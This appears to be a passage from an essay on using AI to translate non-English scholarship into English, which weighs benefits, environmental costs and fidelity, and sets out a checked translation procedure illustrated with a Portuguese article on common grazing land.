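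The interests of these groups can conflict. Most of the Spanish academics whom Cussel and colleagues interviewed wanted their English to read like a native scholar's, and the Braga historian might also accept losing some distinctions to gain a thousand new readers. She is entitled to make that choice about her own reputation, but she can't consent for readers who want to know what the article says or for villagers whose claim to the land disappears.

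### Compared with no English version

Without AI, a non-English article would often have no English version. *Multilingual Scholarly Publishing and Artificial Intelligence Translation Tools* (Bowker, 2025) points out that there are too few professional translators to keep up with the world's research, and that their work is slow and expensive. Few publishers would pay to have an article on Portuguese forestry translated. Anyone who argues that the AI version wrongs the historian who wrote it should therefore ask whether she would be better off with no English version.

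Studies in medicine and ecology have found that leaving out research in other languages also distorts what people know. In *The Lancet* in 1997, Matthias Egger and colleagues compared 40 pairs of clinical trials. Each pair had the same first author, who had published one trial in German and the other in English. The main result was statistically significant in 62% of the English reports but only 35% of the German ones, or about 49% overall. Someone who read only the English reports would therefore think the treatments were more effective than they were.

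In ecology, Tatsuya Amano and colleagues screened 419,679 papers in 16 languages for a 2021 study in *PLOS Biology*. They found 1,234 non-English studies that tested whether a conservation measure worked, compared with 4,412 in English. Adding the non-English studies expanded the evidence's geographical coverage by 12–25% and the number of species covered by 5–32%, although these studies tended to have weaker designs.

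Excluding non-English research doesn't always do much harm. In 2020, Barbara Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues found that removing non-English publications from a sample of Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of medical studies, did not change the reviews' conclusions. One possible reason is that researchers now publish more of their important trials in English. If so, the finding gives little reassurance about history, where scholars still publish much of their work in other languages.

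These studies are a good reason to read more foreign research, and AI can help most where the reader needs facts that translate well. A reviewer who wants to know how many frogs crossed under a Brazilian road needs the numbers, the species and the study design, and can check the numbers against the original tables. A flawed translation of that study is usually much better than none. For the baldio article, the choice between a flawed translation and none is closer. Suppose ten English historians read an AI version. Seven learn that the villagers owned the land, and the other three cite the author as saying that they had only grazing rights. The seven have learned something they would otherwise have missed, but the three citations may mislead others who never look at the article.

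An AI version is most likely to be worse than nothing if it makes readers stop looking further into the work. Someone who knows an untranslated article exists may ask a colleague about it, but someone who has read a fluent summary sees no need to. The harm is much smaller if the reader treats the AI version as a reason to consult the original or a specialist.

### Who pays for the translation

Bowker also asks how AI translation might harm people who never use it. She starts with the case for it, citing research by Amano and others. Non-native speakers of English typically spend 46.6% more time than native speakers reading a paper in English and 50.6% more time writing one. Journals are also about 2.5 times as likely to reject their work. Banning AI tools would keep these scholars at a disadvantage.

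Bowker weighs this against the environmental damage of AI. Companies mine lithium for batteries in one of the driest parts of Chile, and cobalt in the Democratic Republic of Congo, often in dangerous conditions. Some of the toxic electronic waste ends up in Ghana and Nigeria. Many people in these places speak languages that AI translates badly, such as Lingala in Congo and Akan in Ghana, so they bear much of the harm and get little of the benefit. Improving the tools for their languages would take more computing and attract more users, which could increase the damage.

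Bowker also doubts that every community wants scholarly translation. When researchers in Canada submitted a grant application in Cree, the funding council found that potential reviewers spoke the language fluently but weren't used to reading it. A written translation might be a poor way to share knowledge with people who pass it on mainly by speaking.

She concludes that the climate harm from trying to serve every language in scholarly publishing currently outweighs the social benefits. She describes her view as still evolving and acknowledges that she writes as a privileged English speaker. Her point about who bears the harm is strong even without exact totals, but her claim that the harm outweighs the benefits requires them, and she has no common measure for the two. She estimates that a workstation training simple translation models could emit up to 2,500 kg of carbon dioxide in a year,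 roughly as much as the electricity use of two small British households. That figure is little help in estimating the emissions from translating one article.

Her conclusion also concerns a worldwide program for all languages, not one person translating from Portuguese, which AI already handles well. Her most practical finding for that person is that dedicated translation tools use less energy than general chatbots. But a chatbot can follow an instruction to keep *baldio* and explain it, so using a dedicated tool to save energy may lose the distinction.

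### Translation as a national capacity

Fricker, Dotson and Mollema are concerned with people and communities, while Li, writing in *Chinese Social Sciences Today* in August 2026, is concerned mainly with the country. Li compares generative AI to Gutenberg's printing press and calls translation capacity a core measure of a state's soft power and its ability to take part in global governance. In Li's view, translation directly determines how much influence China's account of itself has abroad.

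This partly fits the philosophers' view. If English speakers misunderstand Chinese concepts because Chinese scholars have had little influence on the shared vocabulary, building up China's ability to translate is a sensible response. It would also make China less dependent on foreign companies' models.

But a state's influence is different from a scholar's. A translation that served the national narrative could wrong a Chinese historian who disagreed with that narrative, by making her sound like an official. It could also discredit other people in China. In one of the NewsGuard tests that Kay and colleagues discuss, ChatGPT was prompted to write from the Chinese Communist Party's point of view and described the detention camps for Uyghurs as "vocational education and training centers". Kay and colleagues call this state-sponsored testimonial injustice, because it contradicts the testimony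 of people who were held there. More fluent English would make such a denial more convincing.

Li's article also includes an older standard, that translators should be loyal to the text. Yancong, who translated Buddhist scriptures in Sui-dynasty China, required translators to sincerely cherish the teaching and want to help others. Augustine expected a translator of the Bible to know both languages and sympathize with the subject. Li expects modern translators to have strong "political" qualities as well, which could conflict with that loyalty.

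## Producing an English version that keeps the original's distinctions

An English version is more likely to keep an author's distinctions if someone identifies them before running the model and checks for them afterward. A researcher, librarian or editor can do this in eight steps. Some of the steps have experimental support, mostly from studies of translation out of English, while others are only sensible advice.

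| Step | What it guards against | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Build a term list with a specialist | Merged or inconsistent terms | Several experiments, mostly out of English |
| 2. Keep contested terms in the original, with a gloss | Misleading English associations | Small tests of what readers prefer |
| 3. Translate the full text before summarizing | Omissions that nobody can trace | Mixed results on accuracy |
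| 4. Ask separately for the thesis, opponents and hedges | Summaries that change the subject or strengthen a claim | Advice only |
| 5. Ask the same question in the source language | Answers that depend on the language of the question | Good at finding disagreements, not at settling them |
| 6. Have a reader of the source language check key passages | Fluent mistakes | Support from research on journalism |
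| 7. Seek the author's approval | Misread intentions | Advice only |
| 8. Label the version and cite the original by page | Readers taking the model's words for the author's | Advice only |

### The term list

A specialist first reads the article and lists the words its argument depends on, perhaps ten or twenty. Each entry gives the wording to use in English (a translation or the original word), a short gloss, and any word it must stay distinct from. The entry for *vizinho* might be "householder with full rights in the village; not the same as *morador*".

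Models follow such lists closely. In *It Takes Two*, Jaswal (2025) had GPT-4o revise machine translations from English into German, Spanish and Russian. The revised translations contained the required terms in 39–47% of cases without a list and 98–99% with one. According to the abstract, letting the model handle terms flexibly gives better translations, but in the paper's results the list produced higher overall scores in all three languages.

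GPT-4o used the required terms just as consistently when they were chosen at random, so a mistake in the term list will probably appear in the English version. *Exposing the Cracks* (2025) found that misleading reference material in the prompt significantly harmed translations of idioms, even by Claude Sonnet 4, then a strong commercial model. A second person should therefore check the list before anyone uses it.

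A glossary can also make a translation too uniform. In *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation*, Dahan, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave four fairly small models an expert glossary and had them translate research papers and talks on language technology from English into French. With the glossary, the share of terms in the papers that matched it rose from 78–80% to 85–89%. The human translations matched it 81.5% of the time, partly because people vary their wording. One translator, for example, used two correct French terms for "reported speech" in the same sentence.

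Dahan and colleagues also checked whether related forms of a term stayed related, for example whether an acronym remained an acronym. On the papers, this score fell from 72–74% to 67–69% when the models used the glossary. The researchers report a drop for every model and conclude that glossaries suppress valid variation, but their figures for the talks show a drop for two models and a rise for the other two. The human translations of the papers scored lowest, at 66.1%, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a worse translation.

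For the baldio article, the specialist should note which words the historian uses interchangeably. If she sometimes writes *monte* ("hill") for *baldio* just to avoid repetition, the English can vary too, but if she uses it for land outside the common, *monte* needs its own entry.

An entry with several English options should specify when each applies. *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1, without a dictionary, chose the correct term only 43.5% of the time, although 86.9% of its choices were possible translations. With a dictionary, 98.2% were possible translations, but the paper concludes that the model still couldn't reliably tell which option was right.

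A model can draft the list but can't approve it. *On the Use of LLMs for Specialised Terminology* (2026) tested four models on finding English–French equivalents and found that they helped, but that their stated confidence was only a partial guide to whether they were right. Agreement between models is not much help either. In *Towards Global AI Inclusivity*, Liu, Ouzzani and colleagues (2024) had three older systems translate English AI terms into five languages, and in most of those languages all three agreed on only about 15% of the terms.

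The choice of specialist also matters. *Adapting AI-Assisted Translation Didactics for Chinese–English Political Translation* (2026) proposes that students give AI tools authoritative Chinese political terminology and compare the results with official translations. This method suits a government document, but in an article by a scholar who disagrees with the government, it could replace her terms with the official ones.

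### Instructions and glosses

The instructions should name particular changes to avoid. A general request for accuracy can backfire, as it did when Peters and Chin-Yee asked models for summaries. For the baldio article, the prompt might be:

> Translate the whole article into English. Keep the terms marked on the attached list in Portuguese, and give the list's gloss in square brackets at first use. Add no other explanations. Keep every "perhaps" and "may". Where the Portuguese doesn't say who acted, leave it unstated in English. At the end, list any phrases that could mean two things.

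No experiment has tested this exact prompt, and longer prompts don't always help. In *How well do Large Language Models handle Machine Translation?* (2026), 132 Czech speakers rated GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 translations of Spanish marketing and literary texts. They rated translations made with simple prompts higher than those made with detailed ones. However, they judged naturalness and grammar, not whether the Czech matched the Spanish. A translation that keeps *baldio* would probably lose points for naturalness too, but for a scholarly reader that may be worth it.

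The evidence on adding cultural background is limited. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025), which concerns translation from English into Japanese, notes that details about purpose and audience have improved overall translation quality. But the researchers knew of no published study on whether they also help a model reproduce the formality or directness that the target culture expects. Someone who wants to add a paragraph on Portuguese land law can test whether it helps by translating a page with and without it and having the specialist compare the two.

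Kleidermacher and Zou's small test left it unclear whether readers prefer untranslated terms, but a gloss at least tells them what each term means.

Glosses should come from the list because a model's own additions are hard to judge. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) describes a model that translated "Al's was around the corner" as the Italian for "Al's shop was around the corner", as a good human translator might. Models also invent material, and the researchers had difficulty automatically separating short inventions from helpful explanations. Square brackets at least show the reader which words are not the author's.

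The names of institutions need particular care. *PETra* (2025), a collection of explanations translators have added to texts, treats replacing the name of a foreign administrative body with that of a familiar one as an adaptation to the reader's culture, not as pure translation. A Portuguese *junta de freguesia* resembles an English parish council, but a reader who sees only "parish council" will assume it has an English council's powers. Keeping the Portuguese name and adding "elected parish executive" avoids this.

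### From translation to summary

Translating the full article before summarizing it is useful mainly because someone can then trace each sentence of the summary to a passage. Ryu and colleagues' comparison gave mixed results, so this order isn't clearly more accurate. The term list should prevent some of the damage, and the model can work from both the Portuguese and the English when it writes the summary.

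Before asking for a summary of the Portuguese text, the user should ask the model what the historian claims, whom she disagrees with, and where she limits or qualifies her claims. A general summary can omit her disagreement with an earlier scholar without seeming incomplete, but an empty answer to a direct question is easy to notice. The model should quote the Portuguese and give the page for each answer, so that a bilingual reader can check the answers in minutes.

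The user then picks a question on which the argument depends, such as "According to the author, who owned the baldio?", and asks it in two new conversations, once in English and once in Portuguese, with the article attached to both. If the answers differ, a specialist should look at the passage. Matching answers could still both be wrong.

### Checks that need a person

If others will only cite an article, a reader of the source language can check just the most important passages: the thesis, the sentences that contain terms on the list, the criticism of other scholars, the qualified conclusions, and anything the English reader plans to quote. The checker should read the Portuguese before the translation, because a fluent translation can influence how they understand the original.

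Most of the evidence for human checking comes from texts other than scholarship. CNTI, a research center on news and technology, reviewed 55 studies and articles in *AI Transcription and Translation in Journalism* and concluded that most published translations still need human review. In one of the studies, on translating international news in Tanzania, about 13% of sentences had mistranslations, ambiguities or missed cultural details. Translation from Portuguese into English is probably better, but even a few flaws matter if one of them is in the thesis.

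The author can settle questions that the text leaves open. Approving thirty pages of English is a lot to ask of her, and she may not read English well enough to notice a change of emphasis. Sending her five or six questions in Portuguese, along with the translated thesis and any quotations, is more considerate. Her approval doesn't replace the specialist's check, since she may accept smoother English that hides a distinction her readers need. If she is dead or doesn't reply, the label should show that she hasn't approved the version.

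That label should also include the model, its version, the date, and who checked which passages. A footnote that cites the Portuguese article by page, with "machine translation, checked by" and a name, lets another scholar find the original sentence. Citing only the English would make later writers depend on a text the author didn't write.

### One paragraph from start to finish

Suppose page 14 of the baldio article contains this paragraph:

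> Em 1941 fechou-se o baldio. Os vizinhos, seus donos, protestaram por escrito; os moradores, sem direito ao pasto, não assinaram. É talvez de admitir que a ocupação tenha levado algumas famílias a partir. Não se aproveitaram terras incultas, como entre nós se tem escrito: tirou-se terra a quem a tinha.

The following first output is invented, but each of its faults is of a kind that AI translations can have:

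> In 1941 the Forest Service closed the common. The villagers protested in writing, but residents without grazing rights did not sign. The acquisition drove some families away. It also meant the loss of traditional grazing land, though it is often claimed to have been simply a matter of developing wasteland.

The English version reads well and gets the date and the protest right. But an English reader would conclude that some villagers lost the use of a pasture, while the historian says that the owners lost their land.

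| Portuguese | First output | Correction | What catches the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| *fechou-se o baldio* | "the Forest Service closed the common" | "the *baldio* was closed" | The instruction not to say who acted |
| *Os vizinhos, seus donos* | "The villagers" | "The *vizinhos*, its owners" | The term list, and the question about who owned the land |
| *a ocupação* | "The acquisition" | "the occupation" | The term list |
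| *É talvez de admitir que* | Nothing | "Perhaps one should accept that" | The question about qualified claims |
| *Não se aproveitaram terras incultas* | "not simply a matter of developing wasteland" | A flat denial that anyone put uncultivated land to use | The reader of Portuguese |
| *entre nós* | "as is often claimed" | "Here in Portugal, some have written" | The question about opponents |

Glossing *baldio* as "land that the villagers owned together" would assume what the historian is trying to prove, and "land on which villagers had grazing rights" would suggest that someone else owned it. The specialist therefore chooses a gloss that leaves the question of ownership to the article.

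The last Portuguese sentence is also ambiguous. Earlier writers may have said that the foresters put uncultivated land to use, or they may have denied it. The context favors the first reading. When asked, the author confirms it and adds that she means historians of forestry. The final version is:

> In 1941 the *baldio* [upland grazing land; its ownership is the subject of the article] was closed. The *vizinhos* [householders with full rights in the village], its owners, protested in writing; the *moradores* [other residents], who had no right to the pasture, did not sign. Perhaps one should accept that the occupation led some families to leave. Here in Portugal, some [historians of forestry] have wrongly written that uncultivated land was put to use, when in fact land was taken from those who had it.

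This is nearly twice as long as the first output and less elegant. Most of the extra length comes from glosses that later paragraphs won't need to repeat.

### Screening many papers, and higher stakes

Someone with 200 Portuguese articles to sort can't do all this for each one. For screening, it is enough to give the model the full text, ask for the thesis and the opponents with quotations, and keep any article that might be relevant. The researcher should use the output only to decide whether to read further, and should not cite it. The system may also reject good articles, so a reader of Portuguese should check a random sample of the rejected ones. If 20 checked articles all deserved rejection, as many as 14% of all the rejected articles could still be wrongly rejected, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). With 60 articles, that limit falls to about 5%.

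A translation that will be quoted, taught or used for policy needs more than the standard procedure. A quotation should appear in both languages, after a second specialist has checked it. Students should get the term list with the translation, so they can see which English words involved a choice. If a government or company will rely on the article, someone should compare every sentence with the original. People from the communities the article describes should also read the translation.

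### What publishers and libraries can do

Two academic publishers have announced procedures similar to parts of this one. In 2025, Taylor & Francis said it would use AI to translate books from more than 30 languages into English. It promised to supply the AI with glossaries, copyedit each manuscript, and have its own editors and the book's author review the result. The company spent a year testing tools, partly by having expert translators assess the output, but it included no figures in its announcement.

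According to Publishers Weekly (2025), most of the books will already have come out with a regional publisher, and Taylor & Francis will acquire the English-language rights by contract. Britain's Society of Authors objected that AI translation threatens creators' livelihoods and that the company's AI was probably trained on unlawfully copied work, an objection that an author's approval of her own book doesn't answer.

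The anthropology publisher Hau Books announced *A Framework for Hybrid Translation* in 2026. Under this framework, a language model drafts the translation, and expert translators and specialist editors revise it in several stages. The books will carry a label saying that AI assisted the translation. Hau Books argues that a word's meaning in a theoretical argument always differs from its statistical average, which is a good reason to check key terms. But it has not yet shown that revising an AI draft works as well as translating from scratch, and a reviser may accept the draft's choices too easily.

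Other institutions have required English without helping to provide it. The preprint repository arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals publish them, used to accept papers in other languages if they had an English abstract, but since February 2026 it has required a full English version. Slator, a news site for the translation industry, reports that one reason was that volunteer moderators can't read every language. Authors may use AI translation, but the chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, quoted by Slashdot, called it "good but not good enough" and advised authors to check it. SSRN, another large repository, stopped accepting non-English papers altogether in December 2025. Its help page, *Does SSRN accept non-English submissions?*, cites problems with research integrity and says SSRN doesn't provide translations.

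A library or repository has to settle the rights before it shares AI translations. arXiv's guidance page *Translations* explains that a translation is a derivative work, and that if the original is still in copyright, the translator needs the copyright holder's permission to publish. The copyright holder may be a publisher rather than the author, so a good policy would require permission from both. The catalog record should link the two versions and name the original language, the model and whoever checked the translation.

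Some useful measures require no AI. Bowker, in *Multilingualism in Scholarly Publishing*, recommends that librarians add descriptions in several languages to catalog records and that journals translate their abstracts and tables of contents. She also suggests that editors help authors write in a way that is easy to translate, and that authors state when they searched only for literature in English. But authors who simplify their prose for a machine may lose distinctions before anyone translates it.

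### Four conditions for repairing inequality

In Strasbourg in June 2026, Fragkou, of the Ionian University in Greece, argued that translation can repair inequality between languages under four conditions. It must be *reciprocal* (running in both directions), *visible* (crediting translators and showing how they worked), *rights-based* (leaving authors in control) and *open-access*.

The baldio procedure could make a translation visible through its label and rights-based through the author's approval, and a repository could make it open-access. The procedure does not make translation reciprocal, and neither do the Taylor & Francis and Hau Books programs as announced, since both translate into English.

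Fragkou proposes making translation reciprocal by having publishers pay for a second translation, from the English version into the author's language. This would help a Greek scholar who had to publish in English. The Braga historian's article already exists in Portuguese, so reciprocity for her would mean translating the English research that responds to it.

Two of the proposal's safeguards also conflict. Authors would approve every version, but both texts would carry a CC BY license, which lets anyone adapt a work without permission as long as they credit the author and indicate changes. A publisher could avoid the conflict with a license that allows free copying but not new translations, though that would make it harder for others to correct a bad translation. The four conditions describe fair translation reasonably well, but Fragkou offers no evidence that meeting them reduces inequality.

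### Time, money and who provides them

Most of the cost is specialists' time. As a rough illustration, suppose the baldio article has 10,000 words and a specialist charges $50 an hour. Two hours for the term list, three for checking key passages and one for writing to the author would cost $300. Comparing every sentence and hiring a second reader might add 12 hours and bring the total to $900. A human translator charging 15 cents a word would cost $1,500. Screening takes perhaps five minutes an article, or about eight hours for a hundred.

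These figures are assumptions, and a difficult text could easily double the hours. CNTI cites a 2023 test in which tools for journalists saved considerable time even with human review, but checking a news story is easier than checking a historian's argument. Crowd workers are a cheaper option for some tasks. Liu and colleagues paid about $1,000 to have them translate thousands of AI terms into five languages, but few crowd workers would know the legal difference between a *vizinho* and a *morador*.

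Bowker points out that scholars who are not native English speakers still carry most of the responsibility for translation, and English-only repositories add to it. Taylor & Francis is taking on some of the expense, since its authors will no longer have to arrange a translation before submitting a proposal. When an English-speaking researcher wants to read a Portuguese article, the researcher or a funder should pay the specialist.

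The author's time is easier to overlook. If ten English readers each send the Braga historian six questions, she has sixty to answer, unpaid. If the first reader deposits the term list, the historian's answers and the checked translation in a repository, with her permission and the copyright holder's, the other nine may not need to write to her.
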